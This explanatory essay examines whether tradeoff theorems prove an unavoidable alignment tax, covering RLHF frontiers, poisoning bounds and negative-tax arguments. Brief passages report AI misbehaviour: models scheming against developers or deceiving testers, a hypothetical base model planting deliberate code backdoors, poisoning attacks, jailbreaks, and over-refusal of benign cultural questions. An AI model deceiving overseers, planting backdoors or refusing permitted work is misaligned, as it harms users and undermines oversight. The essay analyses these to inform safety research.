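# Do formal tradeoff theorems in machine learning settle the alignment tax debate?

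## What the alignment tax is and what a tradeoff theorem proves

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that developers give up by building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. In most of the literature, an aligned system is one that tries to do what its operators want. Researchers disagree about whether the tax will always exist. Some point to tradeoff theorems, which are proofs that, under stated assumptions, two desired quantities cannot both be at their best. Machine learning has such proofs for privacy and accuracy, robustness and accuracy, and several other pairs. If such a theorem held for safety and capability in real AI systems, no amount of research could eliminate the tax.

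### From development time to test scores

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. The earliest source on the topic page of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is a February 2017 essay by the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that a careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that took every shortcut, even if both had the same ideas and similar computing power.

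The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The overview slide in Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) separates making AI aligned from making it competent, and the researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment there that the tax applies only to alignment.

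According to a summary on LessWrong, another discussion forum, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can accept it and hold a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can reduce it, either by making easily aligned algorithms more competitive or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. The summary also describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of a system's usefulness, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and none. LessWrong's contributors expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes.

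Experimenters then began to measure the tax. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested language models with and without a prompt of fourteen conversations showing a polite, helpful assistant. On coding tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the tax matters in practice because developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

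*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reduces the measurement to a subtraction:

tax = (test score before safety training) − (test score after safety training)

The formula gives a positive number for a loss and a negative number for a gain, so it leaves open whether safety reduces performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which assumes the point in dispute. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, without presuming a loss.

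A weakness of the subtraction is that its result depends on which tests are used. A model may keep its score on a standard set of exam questions but become more annoying to use, or the reverse.

### Three taxes, and a price for one of them

Performance is only one of the things a developer can lose. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when Leike led alignment research at OpenAI, sorts the costs as follows:

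- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes: researchers' time, computing, payment for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

His figures for the last two are old but give a sense of scale. He guessed that InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, his team could do it in three. He warned against extrapolating from that, because at some point more capable models will need different techniques.

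Which kind of alignment tax matters most depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divided competition between AI systems into performance, cost and date. He argued that if AI progress suddenly accelerated out of control inside one laboratory, a project whose system was twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it arrived 100 days late. If AI spread through the economy over decades, the same delay would hardly matter, and small differences in price and quality would decide the outcome. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to build into their existing training and sacrifices little capability.

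Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in extra computing power, which can be converted into money. Suppose the unaligned model performs at level Z on some task and the aligned model performs worse. If the aligned model needs T% more computing power at the time of use to reach Z, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing power is best-of-N, where the model writes N answers and a scoring program keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to catch up, it does twice the work, and the tax is 100%.

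Leike's other example contains a slip. If the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, he multiplies four by 10% and gets a tax of 40%. But the model would have written one of those four answers anyway, so only three are extra. By the convention that makes best-of-2 a 100% tax, the figure should be 30%. Over ten tasks, the model writes one answer for each of nine tasks and four for the tenth, which makes 13 answers instead of ten.

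Leike thought even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to a rival's model. He thought a much higher tax would be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they have no customers to lose. If such research would cost 1% of the budget of the next AI system before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could afford.

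The unit also only works if enough computing will bring the aligned model back to Z. If no amount will, T has no finite value. A theorem proving that the gap can never close would be far worse news than one proving that closing it takes extra computing.

### What safety training does to a language model

Most measurements of the alignment tax come from language models. A base model is one trained only to predict text. Developers commonly turn it into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

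Left to itself this process can drag the model a long way from where it began, so developers add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RLHF. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × KL

where λ (lambda) sets the price of movement. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take an answer from the new model, divide its new probability by its old one, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the new model gives. If nothing has changed, every ratio is one and the KL is zero.

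*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) starts from the known solution to this problem, which is to multiply each answer's old probability by e raised to the power of its reward divided by λ, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, with rewards 1 and 0, the probability of the better answer rises from 50% to 73% when λ is 1 and to 88% when λ is 0.5.

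### Frontiers and lower bounds

Those two settings are points on a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which one quantity cannot improve without the other getting worse. In the two-answer example, the first setting gains 0.23 in average reward with a KL of 0.11, and the second gains 0.38 with a KL of 0.33. Tripling the KL yields well under twice the gain. No training method can gain more than 0.23 there while keeping the KL at or below 0.11.

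Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved the general version, which holds for any starting model and any reward. The best possible gain in reward equals λ times the sum of the new model's divergence from the old and the old model's divergence from the new. They also showed how to estimate the whole curve from a few thousand of the starting model's answers, before any training. Other frontiers put capability on one axis. *SAHOO* (2026), which deals with AI systems that improve themselves, plots capability against drift away from alignment. A system strictly inside that frontier could become more capable without drifting further, or drift less without losing capability.

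To show that an alignment tax is unavoidable, a theorem would have to prove a lower bound, meaning that every method in a given class loses at least a certain amount of performance. Experiments cannot establish a lower bound on their own. If a laboratory trains a safe model and finds that it scores four points lower on a test, the result shows that the unavoidable loss for that model and test is at most four points. An untried method might lose only one point. But a single safe model with no loss is enough to refute the claim that a loss is inevitable in that setting, provided the model meets the same standard of safety.

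### What follows from removing options

The shortest argument for an unavoidable tax doesn't depend on machine learning. A safety requirement removes options, and nobody does better by having fewer options. This follows from a lemma about constrained optima. Let P be the set of all policies open to a developer, where a policy is a complete way for the system to behave, and let S be the part of P that meets the safety requirement. The highest usefulness in S cannot exceed the highest usefulness in P, because the best policy in S also belongs to P. The two are equal if a best policy in P already meets the requirement.

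Suppose a developer can choose among five policies (the numbers here are made up). The training score comes from an imperfect reward model and does not quite match true usefulness.

| Policy | True usefulness | Training score | Harmful answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 | 60 |
| B | 92 | 90 | 30 |
| C | 88 | 85 | 12 |
| D | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| E | 70 | 65 | 1 |

Suppose two developers must keep harmful answers under a limit, and the limit is then tightened. One developer always finds the policy with the highest true usefulness within the limit, while the other can choose a policy only by its training score.

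| Limit per 1,000 | Choice by true usefulness | Loss from the limit | Choice by training score | Change in true usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B (92) | – | A (80) | – |
| 30 | B (92) | 0 | B (92) | +12 |
| 12 | C (88) | 4 | C (88) | +8 |
| 4 | D (84) | 8 | D (84) | +4 |
| 1 | E (70) | 22 | E (70) | −10 |

The lemma holds in every row for a developer who finds the true optimum, since no limit produces a gain. A limit of 30 produces no loss either, because it rules out policy A but still allows B, the best policy. A loss occurs only when the constraint is binding, meaning that it excludes the option that would otherwise have been best. With a limit of 12, anyone choosing among these five policies loses at least four points. This lower bound depends on the numbers in the table and can't be derived from the lemma alone.

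The developer who follows the training score does better under most of the limits than under none. Without a limit, the flawed score leads the developer to choose A, which is less useful and more harmful than B. This does not contradict the lemma, which compares only the best available policies and does not cover a developer who would not have found the best one.

Real training is closer to the second developer's position. Reward models learn from a finite and noisy set of human judgements, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage from their errors grows exponentially as λ shrinks. They cite a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that true reward eventually falls as training optimizes a flawed score more strongly. So a tighter KL penalty, though a restriction, can make a model better by the standard its developers care about.

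The lemma also assumes a fixed list of policies. If a researcher discovers a sixth policy with a usefulness of 91 and three harmful answers per 1,000, the loss from a limit of four drops from eight points to one, though the lemma remains true. Christiano's second route, reducing the tax, amounts to searching for such policies.

### Five questions for a theorem

A theorem therefore has to hold up under five questions before it proves that a real system must incur an alignment tax. Showing that a requirement restricts choice is far from enough. The Apple result is a good test case because it is exact and directly concerns language models.

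1. **Does the theorem cover every method?** The Apple frontier holds for any algorithm, but only for a fixed reward and a fixed starting model. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a method that changes the starting model, by adding synthetic documents to the data it first learns from. A developer who does that gets a new frontier, and the old one no longer binds.

2. **Do its assumptions fit the data and the deployment?** An earlier limit on reward gains, by Mroueh and Nitsure, required that very high and very low rewards be rare in a precise sense. The Apple theorem drops that condition. To read its curve as a limit on alignment itself, however, one has to suppose that the reward captures what people want, and no real reward model does so perfectly.

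3. **Is the thing lost a capability, and is the thing gained the safety property at issue?** Here the Apple result falls short as evidence for a tax. Its axes are reward and KL, and KL is only a stand-in for how much general ability the model keeps. A model that opened every reply with the same unusual greeting would have a large KL and would be no worse at mathematics. Reward can mislead too, if the score rises for politeness when the worry is about dangerous instructions.

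4. **Is the system near the frontier?** A system well inside it can improve on both counts, so the tradeoff does not yet bite. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared their curve with actual training on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Three widely used training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well below the frontier at every level of KL they tested. Best-of-N came close to it throughout, but at the far end it needed almost 10,000 answers to each question. In Leike's unit that is a tax of nearly 1,000,000%, so a method can be almost perfect on one frontier and useless to a business.

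5. **Is the loss large at realistic values, and does it persist as resources grow?** A proof that the loss is greater than zero is compatible with a loss too small for any customer to notice. The formula matters more than the bare existence of a tradeoff. If a loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training examples, a developer who goes from 10,000 examples to a million cuts it to a tenth. If the formula contains a constant that neither data nor computing touches, that part of the loss stays however much the developer spends.

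## The case that safety must cost capability

One argument for an unavoidable alignment tax does not depend on a theorem. According to this argument, the developer of any advanced AI system will face decisions that are each like a dial, with a safer but less capable system at one end and a more capable but less safe system at the other.

### Dials that trade safety against capability

Testing before release catches some dangerous faults, but the staff, money and computing power it uses can't go into training the next system. Some testing also helps capability, because a team needs to know how well its system works, but beyond a certain amount, more testing improves only safety.

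Developers can also adjust how much humans supervise a system. It works faster if it can carry out plans that nobody has checked, including plans that nobody could understand. A system can also do more with unrestricted internet access, money and extra computers, but its failures will spread faster. Developers must also decide how strictly a system should follow laws and customs, and a very cautious system will pass up some actions that would have turned out well. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) adds a similar case. Telling an AI agent how to do a task, and not just what to achieve, prevents some unpleasant surprises but also some inventive solutions.

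Supporters of this argument expect every safety proposal to let developers trade safety for capability, so they don't reject a proposal for that reason alone. They ask how much capability developers lose by choosing safety. They would discard a proposal only if the safe system could never match an unsafe one, however much time, money and computing power it had, and was also too weak to help with alignment research. They worry about large losses of capability because some developers will be competitive, overconfident or desperate, and will choose the dangerous option.

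A few examples don't prove that dials are inevitable, since somebody could have picked them to fit the conclusion. The argument would be stronger if it also ruled out counterexamples, such as a system that isn't worth testing further. Further testing would be pointless only if the tests couldn't detect the remaining dangers, perhaps because the system deceives its testers, or if everybody were certain that the system was safe. In the first case, cautious people would want to withhold the system, which is a bigger sacrifice than more testing. The second case is hard to imagine for a powerful new system. This reasoning is fairly convincing about time and money, but extra testing, unlike the other dials, doesn't make the finished system less capable.

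A related claim is that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. Suppose an AI raises money for a charity within the law. An AI that also emptied strangers' bank accounts could raise more. This claim is stronger than the constrained-optimum lemma, which implies only that a safety requirement can't improve the best available result. The claim implies that the requirement nearly always makes that result worse.

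Nobody has proved that safety must reduce capability, and supporters of the claim only expect it to be true under suitable definitions. It fails for goals that a safe agent can achieve completely. For example, if a safe program already sorts a list correctly, an unsafe program can't sort it more correctly. The claim is more plausible for open-ended goals such as profit or influence, where there is always more to gain. Even then, the unsafe agent might gain only slightly more, and a developer might never find such an agent.

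### The precedent in control theory

Anwar and colleagues describe tradeoffs between safety and performance as "omnipresent" in engineering. Their example is control theory, the study of how to steer a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, by continually correcting it. Even in simple control problems, protecting a system against the worst possible disturbance worsens its average performance.

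A small made-up problem shows why. A machine tries to hold its position while something pushes it at every step. The controller corrects a fraction k of the current error each time. The cost of a step is the square of the error plus the square of the correction. If the pushes are random and independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of one, the average cost is

(1 + k²) / (2k − k²)

This is lowest when k is about 0.62. But an adversary could push in the same direction every time. Under a constant push of one, the error settles at 1/k and the cost at 1 + 1/k². The best protection against an adversary is to correct the whole error at once (k = 1).

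| Fraction of the error corrected | Average cost under random pushes | Cost under the worst pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The protected controller costs 24% more under ordinary conditions, and no value of k gives the lowest figure in both columns.

Real systems can lose much more. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* that a standard family of worst-case methods often drastically reduces performance under ordinary disturbances. They designed controllers for a mixture of random and worst-case disturbances, and calculated that even where the tradeoff is certain, the size of the loss depends on properties of the system, such as its stability and how easily a controller can influence it.

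Lee and colleagues borrowed their approach from adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs that an adversary has altered to cause mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* traces the safety tax to the same technique, which made image classifiers more robust but less accurate.

A control engineer, however, has equations that describe the machine and a single formula that scores its performance, and nobody has either for a language model. Anwar and colleagues therefore call the evidence mixed. They regard tradeoffs as a long-standing problem for robust image classifiers and for interpretability (the effort to understand how a model works), but find it less clear that language models have a problem of similar size. They also avoid the term "alignment tax", partly because it suggests that paying the tax guarantees an aligned system.

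### Accuracy and security in large models

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct attempt to apply lower bounds to large models. Safety in the paper means the security of training. A secure model does not reveal the private data it learned from, and a few malicious contributors can't change its behaviour by adding bad data (poisoning).

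The argument begins with the source of the data. English Wikipedia contains about four billion words, and all books together perhaps ten trillion. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about a quadrillion words in a decade, a hundred times as many as all books. Social media conversations made up 50% of the training data for one large Google language model, and web pages another 27%. Developers can't verify most of this text. Some of it is private, and some comes from fake accounts.

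The next step in the argument is that accurate models must memorise their training data. Large networks tend to perform best when they fit that data completely, which takes a huge number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The people who supply the data also differ. Some would name Roger Federer as the greatest tennis player of all time, and others Serena Williams. This variety makes it hard to tell a malicious contributor from an honest one with unusual views.

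Existing theorems bear on the argument because training involves averaging. The algorithm repeatedly works out how each contributor's data would change the parameters, then averages those changes. A learning method that was secure on every possible problem would therefore also be a secure way to take averages, and there are proven limits on how accurate secure averages can be. One limit concerns protecting contributors' privacy, and the other concerns contributors who lie. Under the privacy limit, the error grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of people.

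The proof about liars is easy to follow with ten people. Each reports a number between −1 and 1, and one of them may be lying. Nine report −1 and one reports 1. If the person who reported 1 is lying, the honest average is −1. If one of the other nine is lying, the honest average is −7/9, or about −0.78. The reports are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same answer, and that answer must be wrong by at least 1/9 in one of them. With f liars among N people, and contributions of size Δ at most, the largest error that a method risks is at least

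fΔ / (N − f)

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, they calculate that the squared error must be at least a million. They conclude that large models are "bound to be dangerous" and call for a moratorium on rushed deployment.

The figure of a million is less alarming than it looks, because it is the square of the error, which is 1,000. By the same assumption, a single contribution can have a size of a million, so the error is 0.1% of the maximum size. That matches the share of liars and would be the same for a model with any number of parameters. The bound also applies to the error in an average, and doesn't measure how many more questions the model would answer wrongly.

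In the example with ten people, protecting against a liar reduces the largest possible error. A plain average gives −0.8 and can be wrong by 0.2, while the best protected answer, −8/9, is wrong by at most about 0.11. Protection does add about 0.09 to the error if all ten people are honest, or if the liar is one of the nine who reported −1. So there is a tax, but it is roughly proportional to the share of liars that the method guards against.

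The inference from averages to large models is weaker than the theorem itself. A method that is secure on every problem must handle the hardest averaging problem, but a developer needs security only for one model and one body of data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues judge, but do not prove, that secure training is "unlikely to be easier" than secure averaging. They also report an exception, which is that training can resist poisoning if most contributors are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. They consider these conditions unrealistic for language, and they expect that restricting models to verified data would greatly harm performance.

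If they are right about that, security does reduce capability, by an amount that depends on how much trustworthy data developers can obtain. One of their proposals, checking that each contributor is a real person, would lower the share of liars and therefore the bound. Even perfect security would cover only part of safety, because a model that leaked nothing and resisted every poisoning attack could still help a criminal or deceive its user.

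### Two claims of impossibility

Yao (2025) makes more sweeping claims in *The Alignment Trap*, which presents five barriers to safe and highly capable AI: safe systems are too rare to find, too hard to verify, impossible to learn from the available data and too complex to store, and training for capability works against safety. Yao calls the combined case "airtight". If it were, the alignment tax would be infinite, because no sacrifice of performance would make a system safe.

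The claim that safe policies are rare rests partly on a count. A system that receives m yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer has 2^(2^m) possible policies. If only one of them is safe, the safe share is one in 65,536 with four inputs and about one in 10^308 with ten. These figures are the chance of picking the safe policy at random, but AI systems are not trained by random selection. Yao's example of the safe policy is the one that always answers zero, which a network can learn very easily however many alternatives there are.

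The same count would rule out learning chess, which networks can do. Suppose that about 35 of the 4,096 pairs of starting and finishing squares are legal at each turn. A system that picked pairs at random would have less than one chance in 10^82 of making 40 legal moves in a row. Yet *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a language model that learned only from written records of games, with no information about the rules, and made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Memorising games would not explain this, since every game in a sample of 100 differed from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn.

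Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, made a similar objection to a different counting argument, that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers. In their example, a network was trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. The number of ways to assign answers to all possible problems has more than 430 million digits, and almost all the assignments that fit the 992 examples are wrong nearly everywhere else, yet the network learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data and do no better than chance on new data, so bad solutions exist, but ordinary training avoids them.

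Counts may still provide some evidence. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later forum post, compares them to a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than a certain length is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the line. One reader replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of picking an AI system, unless someone built in a lot of specific information. The post's author agreed that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. Training does build in specific information, so whether friendly goals are rare depends mostly on what that information is.

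The chess model is also a reason not to be too optimistic, since training can find a very rare kind of policy and still fall short of a perfect one. If the model's errors are independent, a failure rate of 0.2% per move produces an illegal move in about 8% of 40-move games.

Yao makes a stronger geometric claim, that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume among all possible settings. The proof contradicts itself, because Yao states in it that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. A network whose margin is above the required level would then stay above it after any small enough change, and the settings within reach of such changes have positive volume. Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 random simple linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met a safety threshold of 1%, but the expected number would be zero if safe policies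 had zero volume.

The barrier that bears most directly on the alignment tax concerns gradients, the directions in which a small change to the parameters most improves a given quantity. Yao states that for highly capable systems the gradients of capability and safety generally point in opposing directions, so training for one damages the other. In a proof sketch, Yao argues that capability comes from broad patterns while safety consists of sharp exceptions, and that learning the patterns erodes the exceptions. The sketch doesn't define either quantity mathematically or calculate a gradient, so it assumes the conflict it is supposed to prove. The two gradients do oppose each other on a Pareto frontier, because otherwise some small change would improve both quantities, but Yao would need to show that highly capable systems are on that frontier.

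The result about verification holds up better. Yao turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true for every possible input. Checking whether policies are safe is therefore at least as hard as checking whether such formulas are always true, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. Großmann (2026) also doubts that alignment is solvable, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites Yao only for this result and notes that it concerns the worst case. Many particular systems may be easy to check. When checking is hard, safety takes more time and money, but a safe system does not become less capable.

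A second paper by Yao, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), extends the claim to every type of network that can approximate any continuous function if it is large enough. The most common networks do this by joining many flat pieces, and Yao counts the creases where the pieces meet as "catastrophes". But at a crease only the slope of the output changes, without any jump, and this need not cause harm. Using this definition, Yao calculates that the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters, so even a network with one parameter would be more than 30,000 times too large. Every possible network fails this standard, so it cannot distinguish dangerous networks from harmless ones.

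Yao also reasons that a network able to represent dangerous functions must behave dangerously. This repeats the mistake in the count, because what a network could learn doesn't determine what it does learn. Yao concedes that networks are useful in practice and that random inputs seldom trigger the predicted failures. This leaves only the observation that adversaries can find inputs that make networks fail, which researchers already knew.

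### Safety limits that tighten as AI improves

The most useful idea in *The Alignment Trap* doesn't depend on its faulty proofs. Yao points out that people tolerate fewer accidents when each accident could do more harm. Risk analysts often express this as

F × N^α ≤ k

where F is how often an accident may happen, N is the number of deaths it would cause, k is a constant, and α is at least one. If α is one, a system that could kill ten times as many people must fail a tenth as often. Yao thinks that very powerful systems will need an error rate below one in a billion. At 1,000 decisions a second, even that rate means a failure every 11.6 days.

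Together with the constrained-optimum lemma, this makes a reasonable case that the alignment tax will become harder to avoid. For a fixed set of policies, tightening the limit cannot reduce the loss. A requirement that doesn't make a chatbot less useful might still exclude the most useful way to run a power grid.

The argument doesn't establish how large the loss would be, and new methods could lower the tax even while the safety standard rises.

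## The case that the cost can be removed or kept small

Researchers who expect new methods to lower the alignment tax disagree about how far it can fall. Some treat the tax as an engineering defect and think the right safety method will make a system more capable. Others accept that there will always be some tax, but think developers can choose its size and which of a system's actions it affects.

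### The argument for negative taxes

LessWrong's contributors list "no tax" as the best case. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), an essay from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, proposes a better case in which a safety measure raises a system's performance. A safety method with no tax gives a company no commercial reason to adopt it. If the method made the system more capable, even a company that cared nothing about safety would have to use it to keep up with its rivals.

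AE Studio's main example is RLHF. In early experiments, it improved large models, and the leading laboratories all adopted it, probably for competitive reasons. AE Studio adds that GPT-4 is both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model. One reader replied that usefulness and alignment are nearly the same measurement here, since a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned. The reader suggested that there would be a real tax if the base model sometimes wrote professional code with a subtle, deliberate backdoor, while the RLHF version reliably wrote a novice's code with no backdoor. A comparison of average helpfulness could miss this loss because it hides how good the base model is at its best.

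Another example is process supervision, rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, not just the final answer. AE Studio credits it for the results of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. o1 did four times better on a hard test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). But as another reader pointed out, OpenAI's public documents don't state whether o1's training used process supervision. AE Studio is most hopeful about a third idea, building in the processes that make people consider each other, such as empathy. It offers this as a suspicion, without test results.

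In *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025), AE Studio compares safety research with solar power, which fell in price from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. The analogy suits a falling tax better than a negative one, because solar power was expensive for decades before it became the cheap option. The essay also lists ten papers in which safety techniques improved performance. A sceptic could call some of these techniques capability research, because they aim to get more correct answers, for example by giving a model feedback on each step of a maths problem. AE Studio concedes that not every technique has a negative tax and that methods like these are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

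*The Alignment Veto* (2025) provides better evidence of an engineering defect. It tested 26 language models on cultural questions covering 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. On some of the refused questions, a model's internal probabilities still matched data from real people, so the training had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. In two model families, the gap in refusals grew with each later stage of training. The gap had no clear relation to model size (a correlation of 0.17), but a sample of only 17 models can't rule out a moderate link. If the training recipe causes these refusals, a better recipe might remove them.

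### Safety that pays commercially

A company can also profit from safety without any gain in performance. Some advocates of this approach use the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects to both help align very powerful AI and increase profits within 3–12 months. RLHF is again an example. An early version of GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, once suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. Selling that version would have been a liability for OpenAI. Avoiding such scandals can be worth more to a company than a few points on a test, so a method can lower performance and still be a windfall.

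A less familiar example is factored cognition, in which software divides a hard problem into small tasks that people can supervise. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, builds its product this way because its customers stake their reputations on the results and are paying partly for a transparent process.

According to the windfall argument, start-ups look for profit among the options they know about, usually only a month or two ahead, so they miss windfalls that nobody has pointed out. Researchers can find and publicise these options, and governments can create more of them by making unsafe methods expensive. It is less clear how much safety a market will supply on its own. Customers pay for accuracy because they suffer from mistakes, but they may not pay to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people.

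### Choosing the right comparison

A reader of AE Studio's first essay objected that a technique can improve both safety and capability without having a negative tax. The reader gave the example of an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of a plan before acting. Checking whether the plan will work makes the agent more capable. Checking whether it is also ethical takes slightly longer, so the safe agent has a small positive tax compared with one that checks only for success. RLHF may be similar, because raters tend to reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reader expected that rewarding helpfulness alone would produce a more capable model.

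Suppose a base model scores 60 on some test, a safety-trained version scores 75, and a version trained only to be helpful scores 78. The tax is −15 compared with the base model and +3 compared with the helpful-only model. A company deciding what to sell would compare the two trained versions. A negative tax relative to the base model therefore doesn't show whether the safety part of the training lowered the score.

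AE Studio accepted that the agent's checks have no negative tax of their own, because developers can use them for either purpose, but maintained that RLHF inherently improves both safety and capability. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because companies can leave the safety part out, as they do when they build helpful-only models for testing. AE Studio's broader claim, that a technique can shift the whole tradeoff curve, is easier to defend. Developers would then get more of both safety and capability, even if they still had to trade one for the other along the new curve. AE Studio also agreed with another reader that safety research could raise capability on average while safe powerful AI remained harder to build than dangerous powerful AI.

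Experimenters can test the objection by training two models on the same data and rewarding safety in only one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, did something close to this at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They also trained a baseline model on standard data with the same amount of computing power. The new model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment tests, with a mean improvement of 9.1 percentage points. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

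Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. This model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten representative tests, several of them about health. The model trained with safety rewards was better on seven. The health tests give credit for accuracy and good guidance, which users value, so the safety reward produced a useful improvement that the helpfulness reward did not. But these tests also give some credit for caution, and a reward designed for medical accuracy might have worked just as well. The experiment is good evidence that some safety training is useful, but weaker evidence that it improves general capability.

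A capability gain can also look like a safety gain. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. According to the summary in *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, around half of the tests correlated highly with capability. If a method raises a model's maths score and its score on one of those tests, it may only have made the model more capable.

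A low tax also matters little if the safety doesn't last. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that its synthetic documents had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less success with a similar method. Documents about misbehaving AI made a model less aligned in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic chats and tasks, documents about well-behaved AI produced about the same alignment scores as documents about misbehaving AI.

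### Buying the cheapest safety first

If making a model safer still makes it less useful, the next question is how developers will respond. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness and chooses the measures that remove the most risk for each unit lost.

Suppose that monitoring lowers usefulness by one point and risk by ten units, human review lowers them by two points and eight units, and restricting internet access lowers them by five points and ten units. A developer willing to lose up to four points of usefulness will choose monitoring and review, which remove 18 units of risk. Safety advocates who want to remove 28 units could persuade the developer to accept a loss of eight points. Or they could invent a way of restricting internet access that lowers usefulness by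 only one point, and the developer could use all three measures within the original limit.

This model fits a developer that shares the advocates' beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and the developer thinks it would be disastrous to let it catch up. One reader noted that only better technology helps in that case, since the developer already makes the tradeoff the advocates would make. The model also fits a developer that worries less about the risk but makes concessions to valuable employees who might quit. If the employees can choose the concessions, they will choose the ones that remove the most risk relative to what the developer gives up.

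The model fits badly when the pressure comes from people who don't share the developer's beliefs. A developer that wants to placate the public, poorly informed staff or a regulator will choose whatever does so most cheaply, even if it removes little risk. Laws that require specific precautions have a similar problem, because legislators must choose the precautions in advance and favour ones that inspectors can verify. A legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would encourage efficient tradeoffs, but Redwood Research doubts that such a limit will matter much. It expects companies to impose a risk of roughly 10% or 20% a year, and thinks that governments that believed this would act far more drastically.

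Redwood Research thinks it's plausible that outside pressure of this kind will matter more than efficient bargaining. If so, a low tax makes a safety measure easier to adopt but doesn't determine whether companies adopt it. Researchers would have more reason to work on measures that outsiders can check and that still work when a company has little interest in them.

### A tax that changes with capability

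The cost of safety may also change as AI becomes more powerful. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines the tax at a given level of capability as the ratio of the safety investment a technology needs at that level to the total investment in its capability. This tax includes research as well as running costs, so it is closer to Leike's development tax than to a loss of performance.

Some problems have a solution that engineers can keep applying at little cost, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others, such as computer security, need continual work because advances in the underlying technology keep giving attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture of the two.

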